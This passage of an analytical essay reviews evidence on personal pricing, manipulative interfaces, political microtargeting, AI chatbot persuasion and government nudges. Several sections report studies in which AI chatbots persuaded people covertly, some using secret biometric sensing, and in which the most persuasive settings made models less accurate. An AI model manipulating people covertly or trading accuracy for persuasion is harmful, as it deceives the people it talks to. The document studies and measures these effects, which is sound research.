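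That defence doesn't apply to Cara's case. She would have been better off buying nothing, and the personal price increases her loss. Her purchase is also a waste, because the product cost more to make than it is worth to her. Personal pricing can also harm people whom a single price protected. A customer who thinks the product is worth £60 when it is worth £30 won't buy it at a single price of £70, but will buy it at a personal price of £60 and lose £30.

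The seller doesn't need to know which kind of customer it is dealing with. An algorithm trained on past purchases predicts only that Ann and Cara will both pay a high price, so it can exploit Cara's mistake without anyone intending it to.

### Screens that everyone sees

The best experimental evidence on manipulative interfaces does not involve predicting individuals' behaviour. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a sample of Americans a dubious identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. One group could accept or decline. A second group saw a mildly manipulative version, in which the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people had to state that they did not want to protect their data in order to decline. To decline, a third group also had to sit through several screens of information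 with a countdown timer and answer a confusingly worded question.

About 11% of the first group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of the second and 42% of the third. Charging $8.99 a month instead of $2.99 did not significantly reduce the number who accepted, so the screens seem to have mattered more than the price.

The mild version may be more worrying than the aggressive one, because it more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash. The aggressive version made people angry, which would lose a real company some goodwill. People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild version, so a company can affect vulnerable people more than others even when it shows everyone the same screen.

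In a second experiment, the researchers tested the techniques separately. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and obstructing people who tried to decline were among the most effective. But the participants were taking a survey and had not gone looking for the product, so the percentages do not apply directly to an ordinary shop.

The Amazon Prime case concerned the same kind of design on a far larger scale. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without their informed consent and then made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks over four pages with fifteen options, and staff called the process Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon denied wrongdoing. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, it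 agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people.

The case shows that a very large company with many competitors can find it worthwhile to make leaving difficult. The settlement doesn't measure how much harm was done, though, and some of those 35 million people no doubt wanted Prime. The complaint was about screens that customers in general had to go through, so designing them required, at most, predicting how customers behave as a group.

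### Offers chosen for one person

Companies do collect the information they would need to go further. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes online sellers who constantly adjust the language, colours and layout of their sites, and use the resulting data to build more detailed customer profiles. Evidence of how they use an individual's profile is harder to find.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission published the first findings of a study of "surveillance pricing", which means using personal data to set the price someone sees. It had ordered companies that sell pricing software and advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over documents. The documents showed that their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients. In one illustration, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees more expensive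 baby thermometers at the top of the search results.

That illustration was hypothetical, as were the others the Commission published. The study established that the tools existed and that retailers were paying for them, but not how often two people saw different prices for the same thing because of their profiles, let alone how often the difference resulted from someone's mistake.

Personal pricing can be profitable. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers to advertise jobs. They showed new customers randomly chosen prices, trained a model on who signed up, and tested its prices on further customers. They estimate that personal prices raised profits by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a group lost, although more than 60% of them would have paid less than under the single price.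 These customers were businesses that knew fairly well what a job advertisement was worth to them, so the experiment is closer to the cases of Ann and Ben than to Cara's.

The clearest documented use of individual prediction on someone with a known weakness comes from gambling. In 2021 the *New York Times* reporter Adam Satariano described the records that Sky Bet, a popular British betting app, and its suppliers held on one customer with a gambling addiction. After he stopped betting, profiling software marked him as a customer to "win back". A predictive model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. He received an email promoting slot machines after marketing software flagged him as likely to open it.

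Sky Bet predicted the behaviour of individual customers and acted on those predictions. The records do not show that it was looking for addicts, but a model trained to find valuable customers in this industry will tend to find addicts anyway. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the British gambling industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

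British operators also use betting records to identify people who may be gambling harmfully, from signs such as a sudden rise in deposits or a run of late-night bets. A company that tries both to protect customers and to win them back must decide which aim comes first when the most valuable customers to win back are also the most at risk.

One man's records can't show how much difference the predictions made, since he might have returned to gambling anyway. To measure that, a company would have to assign customers to groups at random, as a bank did in 2026. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on two field experiments with about 330,000 customers, described in a working paper by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School. The bank's existing models helped to select customers for an offer. The bank then sent one group its usual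 messages, while for the other it used digital twins built from account and spending data to help choose how to present the offer.

The twin-assisted process led 6% more people to take a credit card and 25% more to move their salary payments to the bank. These increases are relative: if 2% of customers would have taken the card with the usual messages, a 6% increase would raise that to 2.12%, which is about one extra customer in 800. The credit card result was only marginally significant.

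The experiments also can't show that the twins produced these gains, because customers in the twin group also received more varied messages. Some of the new messages may have been better than the old ones for everybody, in which case the bank could have sent them without simulating anyone. To isolate the twins' effect, the bank would need a third group that received the same mix of messages, assigned at random. The difference in results between that group and the twin group would measure the value of matching messages to customers.

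That difference may well be smaller than the headline figures. In the survey experiments by Peng and colleagues, the personal record added little to basic demographic facts. But the bank's twins had real financial data, and choosing between a few messages may be easier than predicting answers to new questions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how twins perform in real marketing. Oliver Wyman also funded the bank study, and the first twelve authors work there.

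Even a perfectly isolated effect would not show whether the twins had served the bank's customers or exploited them, because the reported results measure only how many people accepted an offer. A message that clearly explained a suitable card could raise that number by the same amount as one that played on a customer's overconfidence about repaying. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to follow the new cardholders for a year or two and see how many paid interest and penalties they had not expected.

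## Microtargeting: does knowing the person make a message more persuasive?

The bank's experiments with digital twins left open whether matching messages to customers makes them more effective. Researchers of political persuasion have tested the effect of matching many times. Microtargeting means using data about each person to choose which message they receive. The public began to worry about it after the 2016 US election, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed some credit for Donald Trump's victory.

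### What targeting can add

Let τ_m(x) be the average effect of message m on people with characteristics x, such as how many points it moves their support for a policy. The gain from targeting is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m \tau_m(X)\Big]-\max_m \mathbb{E}\big[\tau_m(X)\big].$$

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on people like them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the single best message. In an invented example, a campaign has two messages for an electorate of two equally large groups.

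| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best message for each group | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Perfect targeting yields 3.5 points, compared with 3 for sending message A to everyone. If A moved the second group by 3 points or more, targeting would add nothing, because A would be the best choice for everybody. A campaign can therefore gain nothing from targeting even when people respond very differently to the same message.

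The campaign also has to guess which group each voter belongs to. If it guesses right with probability q in both groups, the average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[4q+(1-q)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[3q+2(1-q)\big]=1.5+2q,$$

which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.75. A campaign whose classifier is right 70% of the time would do better to ignore it and send everyone message A.

The apparent benefit of targeting depends heavily on what an experimenter compares it with. In this example, correctly targeted messages beat the best single message by half a point, a randomly chosen message by 1 point, and a deliberately mismatched one by 2 points.

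### From Facebook likes to Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that a model could predict personal traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it could tell which was which 85% of the time. In a 2015 follow-up study, the model's personality ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' ratings. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) lists later experiments in which ads matched to someone's personality did better than other ads. This kind of profiling no longer requires likes, since *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that a language model can work out someone's politics from what they write online.

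A model that judges people more accurately than their friends do may still not be accurate enough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.56 puts about 69% of people in the correct half of the scale, and the campaign in the invented example needed 75%.

Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data from an academic. About 270,000 people had installed his personality quiz, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz's users about what it collected, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its own privacy failures. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized Cambridge Analytica's files and reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology.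 Some of the company's staff had doubted that its predictions were reliable. The investigators established that the company had misused data, but not that its psychological profiles had changed anyone's vote.

Better evidence for such profiles seemed to come from three advertising experiments that Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published in 2017. They used likes to find audiences on Facebook, such as extraverts and introverts, and showed each audience ads written for its own type or the opposite one. The ads reached more than 3.5 million people. Ads that matched their audience brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. The largest increase in purchases came from a beauty retailer's campaign, which compared matched ads with mismatched ones, but only about 390 of the 3.1 million people it reached bought anything.

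Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that nobody had assigned these ads to people at random. Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see an ad, favouring those who seem likely to respond. The people who saw the matched ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain the effect. Outsiders can't easily settle the point because they can't see how the software selected people.

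### Tests against a single good message

Later experimenters avoided the problem by choosing who saw which message. In 2022 Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made video ads about two policies, a US immigration bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of the ads or only read basic information about the policy. The team used a machine-learning model to estimate from their responses which ad worked best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the ad predicted to work best on them, the ad that had worked best on average, a random ad, or the basic information alone.

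According to MIT News' account of the study, choosing the ad by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. The 70% is relative, so if the best single ad moved opinion by 2 points, a targeted one would move it by 3.4. The gain varied a lot between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment with a less common kind of campaign.

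Many US states record voters' party registration, so a campaign can do this kind of targeting without a personality profile. Further attributes may have failed to help partly for statistical reasons. Four yes-or-no attributes divide people into sixteen groups, and the model has to estimate each ad's effect in every group from a limited number of responses.

*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* suggests that more data can help. The study used messages meant to persuade people to choose efficient light bulbs. With ten facts about each person, targeting lowered the average energy intensity of their choices from 1.87 under the best single message to 1.86. With twenty facts, it lowered the average from 1.88 to 1.84. A drop of 0.01 can mean over 0.5% less energy used. However, the researchers obtained these figures by rerunning their model on the same data with fewer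 facts, whereas Tappin's team tried its targeting on new people.

Sellers may also be better placed to target than politicians. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, notes that Facebook can find out whether someone bought an advertised product and use that information to improve its targeting. Campaigns get much less reliable information about what voters think or how they vote, but they can test ads on survey respondents. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments by 51 American campaigns, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The best single message is therefore a realistic standard for judging targeting, because a well-run campaign would otherwise send that message.

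Tappin's team could only choose among ads it had already made, whereas a language model can write a new message for each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with more than 8,000 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote each tailored message using the recipient's answers about their demographics and politics. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the generic ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the type or number of attributes used for tailoring did not make the messages more persuasive.

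Other researchers warned against reading too much into this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit from personalisation.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that compared a generic message with customised messages and two kinds of interactive conversation. Nearly all of these moved people's attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither customising the message nor talking to the reader was demonstrably more persuasive than the generic message.

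These experiments could easily have missed a small benefit, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was large enough to measure one. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers personalised conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, trained the model on conversations labelled with such information and nine further facts about each person, or used a second model with all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several replies.

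Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes personalisation in this result as "again ineffective", which is slightly too strong because the gain is small but clearly not zero.

Other changes made a much bigger difference. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. On that basis, knowing the person added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true, since the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

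### A debate experiment and its correction

The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion by AI comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 900 Americans with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a subject such as school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

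The outcome was the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in the odds | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | No |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | No |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | Yes |

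The figure of 81.2% attracted a lot of attention, but it combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the second effect. The original article reported that this difference was also significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and changed the P value to 0.07, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard.

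Salvi and colleagues' best estimate is still that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, which would be a large benefit. But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. They now say they can't conclusively show from this comparison that personalisation helped.

### Why the results differ

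After the correction, the debate experiment no longer contradicts the larger studies, but several others still report that personalised messages work. A good part of the difference comes from what those studies compare personalised messages with. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write political messages for liberals and for conservatives. People rated the messages that suited their own politics as more persuasive, and said they would donate more to a politician who used them. The difference in donations was about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism. This result compares matched messages with mismatched ones. In the invented campaign, the same kind of comparison made targeting look four times as valuable as it was.

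Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also measured how closely ads matched readers' personalities. They found a small but consistent advantage for ads that matched. They estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people, and moving from the worst match to the best would persuade another 11,405. Neither figure measures how tailored ads would compare with one well-tested ad for everyone.

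The studies also measured persuasion differently. Simchon and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that people often like the messages that persuade them, but making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily change anyone's attitude. Tappin's team and both of Hackenburg's experiments measured opinions about the issue itself, and tailoring messages with detailed personal data had little or no effect on those opinions.

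The format probably matters too. In a conversation, people tell a chatbot what they think and what bothers them, so it can adapt to them even without a profile. The British experiments therefore measured how much a profile adds to the information people already volunteer. But in the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. The debaters also had to defend a side the researchers had assigned them, which is unlike most attempts at persuasion.

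Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether tailoring a conversation to someone's values persuades them more than only answering what they say. They studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In two versions of an AI conversation, the model used information to answer the particular claim the person had made, and in one of these it also tailored the conversation to the person's values. Both versions weakened people's belief in the claim, with no significant difference between them. Because both versions responded to what the person had said, the experiment doesn't show how much those relevant answers contributed.

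Differences between samples may explain some of the rest. Party divides Americans on many subjects, so knowing an American's party may reveal more about which argument will work than knowing someone's party would in other countries. Sample size matters more. With about 150 debates for each kind of opponent, Salvi and colleagues could detect only a large benefit, and small studies that do find a statistically significant effect tend to overstate it.

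### Donation appeals and hidden sensors

Two experiments from 2026 measured how people used small sums of money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people six short social media appeals for cancer charities. Some were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a quite different kind of person. Readers could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

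In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalised appeals did worse. In the second, with 642 people, the average personalised appeal received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus and the average generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. All six appeals also competed for the same bonus, so a more attractive appeal could have taken money from the others without making anyone more generous.

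Both experiments used the same AI-written appeals, and readers did not find the personalised ones more persuasive than the generic ones in either. Authorship had a more consistent effect, with AI-written appeals receiving more money than human-written ones both times, though again the amounts were tiny.

More unsettlingly, a chatbot could adapt to reactions that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset passed data on their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. During the first two conversations, nobody had told the participants about this.

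While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the data than when it didn't. Across all conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing than without (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

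These effects are large, but the sample was very small, and when sensing was on, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which might have made it more persuasive regardless of the sensor data. A better test would give a second chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heartbeat data, to show whether the person's own data added anything.

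### Warnings

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning removes any advantage personalised ads have. Participants in three experiments (666, 432 and 669 people) saw political ads that did or did not match their personality, some with a pop-up warning about possible microtargeting. They rated the matching ads as more persuasive, and the warnings made no meaningful difference. The experiments again measured ratings of the ads, not changes in political opinion.

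Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a different warning. Some of their 3,208 American participants read that language models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively, then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

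The two results are compatible because Orchinik and Rand tested resistance to persuasion in general, while Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning would cancel a tailored ad's advantage over an untailored one. If a warning halved every effect in the invented campaign, targeting would yield 1.75 points and the best single message 1.5. People would be better protected, but targeting would keep the same proportional advantage. It may also be easier to doubt a chatbot's facts than to notice that an ad's style suits one's personality.

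### Strong persuasion without a profile

Together, these experiments show that AI can be very persuasive while personal data adds little. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI systems against professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems won reliably, even when the experts could choose their issues and prepare. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

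Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, a conversation with a chatbot shifted preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by a couple of points out of 100, Rand told Scientific American. He thought this was substantially more than one would expect from a traditional campaign ad. The Spokesman-Review reported that in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, about one voter in ten switched to the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

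All these participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people that was closer to everyday use. Some received a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, over ten times as much. The experiment did not test personalisation, but it suggests that getting people to listen to a political argument is a bigger obstacle than tailoring the argument to each person.

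Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections faced the same obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns let chatbots exchange text messages with voters. The chatbots recorded what people cared about, and some tried to change their minds. One supplier, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and around fifty by July 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026).

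Another supplier told NPR that 5% to 10% of people reply to such texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. So between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have an exchange that long. If it moved them by 10 points, about the effect of the fact-heavy chatbots in the British experiments, the average effect on everyone contacted would be between 0.05 and 0.2 points. This estimate is rough because people who answer a campaign's texts are unusual. There seems to be no published randomised trial of how these chatbots affected votes in the midterms, with or without personal data.

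### Choosing whom to contact, and whom to discourage

The gain defined at the start, G, assumes that everyone receives some message. A campaign or a fraudster with a small budget may care more about whom to contact. Suppose a message moves one person in ten by 10 points and has no effect on anyone else. Sending it to people at random moves them by 1 point on average, while sending it only to the susceptible people moves them by 10. G is still zero, because there is only one message to choose from. Experiments that compare tailored and generic messages therefore can't detect the benefit of using personal data to choose whom to contact.

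In politics, the evidence that microtargeting works comes mainly from simulations. Madsen and Pilditch (2018), in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, simulated an electorate in which campaigns could concentrate on voters who already liked their candidate. These campaigns were more efficient than ones that addressed everybody, but the simulated voters followed the researchers' own theory of how voters respond. Targeting may work less well on real voters. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work*, notes that political ads have consistently had small and uniform effects, and if everyone responds about equally, there are no especially susceptible people for campaigns to target.

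Targeting financial aid reminders showed that choosing whom to contact can work elsewhere, but it relied on data from a randomised trial of the reminder itself. A company that regularly tests its offers on customers has this kind of data and could use it to find the people most easily talked into a bad purchase.

A campaign can also gain by persuading its opponent's supporters not to vote, which an average change in attitude would not reveal. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) presents a theoretical model of how targeted information could do this. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained what it described as the voter database of Trump's 2016 campaign, which had put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The label suggests that the campaign considered discouraging these people from voting, but it doesn't show whether any ads kept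 them at home.

A field experiment directly measured how an $8.9 million online advertising programme affected turnout in the 2020 election. For eight months, the programme tried to turn persuadable voters in five closely contested states against Trump. The experiment covered two million people, some of whom were randomly left out of the programme. The ads did not change turnout on average, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a model had classed as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, although the fall on its own is not. Ads designed to discourage people from voting might affect turnout more than these ads, whose aim was to change votes, but a randomised trial of them would be hard to justify.

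## What nudges achieve and whether tailoring them helps

Governments also try to influence people with carefully worded messages, usually for the recipients' own benefit. Many of these are nudges, which change how people see their options without banning any or much altering the incentives. A tax office might rewrite a confusing letter, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they object. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and by 2017 governments around the world had more than 200 nudge teams. These teams' record is the best available test of how much behavioural science can help while the rules stay mostly the same.

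### Selective publication

In 2022 Mertens and three colleagues combined 447 estimates of nudges' effects from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 67th percentile. Soon afterwards, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that little of this average would remain if unpublished studies could be counted.

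Researchers are more likely to write up a statistically significant result, and journals are more likely to print it. In a small trial, only a large estimate is significant. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by τ = 1.4 percentage points, and each trial of it has a standard error of s = 2.25 points. An estimate has to exceed 1.96s, or 4.4 points, to count as a significant success. If only those trials appear in print, the average published estimate is

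$$\tau+s\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)},\qquad c=1.96-\frac{\tau}{s},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This comes to about 5.5 points, nearly four times the truth, although every researcher reported their own trial honestly. About one trial in eleven gets into print, by luck.

Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias by averaging over many statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others use the fact that selection exaggerates effects most in small, imprecise studies. The table gives average effects in standard deviations. The last column uses only the most precise estimate from each study.

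| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title is easy to misread. For all nudges together, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a positive one. When the analysis included only the most precise estimates, the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Among the three types of nudge, the evidence for a zero average was strong for information and moderate for assistance. True effects also appeared to vary between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero.

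Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more basic objection, to the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Maier and colleagues' method relies on this assumption, as does that of a second team, which arrived at an average of −0.01. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, so under this assumption many negative results must be missing. The same data would also appear if most nudges did little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. We can't tell from the published results alone which explanation is true.

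Replication Index's own estimate, which does not assume a bell curve, is an average effect of 0.37 for nudges that moved people in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average is less useful to a government than it sounds because it excludes nudges that moved people the wrong way, and nobody knows in advance which nudges will do that.

An average over such different studies may not mean much. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who cleared their plates all ate the same amount, so the standard deviation was tiny, which inflated the standardised effect. Measured by total calories, the effect was about 0.80. The same arithmetic inflated the effect sizes of simulated participants who were too alike. Whether a bigger portion is a nudge is also debatable.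 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, concludes that problems like these make the averages meaningless.

Adding more studies hasn't resolved the dispute. Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) summarises an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The analysis found a small positive average effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and most of the meta-analyses were poor quality.

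### Two nudge units that kept every result

A better way to deal with missing studies is to use a complete set of records. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained such records from two large American nudge units, the federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. In the units' 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

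DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government nudge results to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

In the earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical nudge in a journal reached 484 people and the typical government one about 10,000. The standard error of 2.25 points in the example above is roughly that of the typical journal trial. For the typical government trial it is about 0.29, small enough that almost every trial of a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would be statistically significant. So even if the units had hidden their failures, the average would hardly have changed.

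An extra 1.4 percentage points is small but useful. A letter to 100,000 people would lead about 1,400 more to act, and rewording a letter that has to go out anyway costs next to nothing. Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* defends nudging largely on the basis of these trials, because publication bias can't explain their results.

The figure may also understate what behavioural science can do, since these units could seldom change a default. DellaVigna and Linos found only one trial that did, and left it out to keep the others comparable. A seller can set defaults because it designs its own sign-up page, and people who want to exploit a habit often have more control over how a choice is presented than people who want to help. The aggressive screens that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested raised acceptance of a dubious product by about 31 points. That number isn't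 directly comparable with the units' figure, because clicking "accept" in a survey is much easier than, say, bringing a house up to code.

The working paper also reports people's predictions of the government results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect, but people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95. The others probably relied on the published studies. Language models learn from the same studies, and Chiron's simulated groups were fitted directly to published results. Complete trial records like those of the two units would probably be better training data for forecasting effect sizes.

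### Automatic enrolment over a working life

Defaults have the strongest reputation of any nudge, and automatic enrolment in pensions is the standard example. Its best-known figures measure how many employees are in the plan after some months in the job. But how much money stays in the plan is what matters for retirement, and Choi and colleagues measured that at nine American companies. Between 2005 and 2011, these companies introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, but only for new employees. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

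They expressed each person's saving as the constant contribution rate that would have left the same balance, after withdrawals, when that person left the job. Automatic enrolment alone raised this rate by 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone who earns $50,000. Adding automatic increases to a plan with automatic enrolment raised it by another 0.2% of income. The average gain across all nine companies was 0.6% of income, but the older method of extrapolating from the first year in the job would have estimated 2.6%.

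Part of the gain disappears because the comparison group catches up. Employees who had to sign up themselves often did so later, and then raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Many people also opted out of the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase.

Most of the other losses occur when people change jobs. Those who leave early may forfeit some of what their employer paid in, and departing employees cashed out 42% of their balances. That money won't pay for their retirement, though someone between jobs may badly need it.

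Nine companies is a small sample, and employees elsewhere seem more willing to accept automatic increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed the higher acceptance rates found among clients of Vanguard, a large pension provider, the combined policy raised saving by 1.1% of income instead of 0.8%, which is still far below the early estimates.

A behavioural model could have predicted enrolment perfectly and still been badly wrong about retirement savings. People who end up in a plan by default because they give too little weight to the future are also likely to spend the money when they can withdraw it. The remedies that Choi and colleagues discuss are mostly changes to the pension system, such as making old accounts harder to cash out or carrying workers' contribution rates over to their next job.

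### Which students to remind

If a nudge works on some people and not on others, sending it to the right ones should help. The City University of New York's randomised trial of student aid reminders, with texts such as "Many people renew in 30min or less", is a good test. In 2017 the trial included 25,167 students. Athey and colleagues supposed that the university could have reminded only half of them, and compared several ways to choose that half.

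A common approach is to predict which students will fail to act and help them first. This needs only past records, and it seems fair, because these students have the most to gain. Another approach is to estimate how much the reminder changes each kind of student's behaviour and start with the students it affects most. The researchers did this with a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits students into groups whose responses to the reminder differ as much as possible. To estimate the effect on a particular student, it compares reminded and unreminded students who often fall into the same group as that student.

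They also tried a much simpler model of the effect,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha(x)+\beta t,$$

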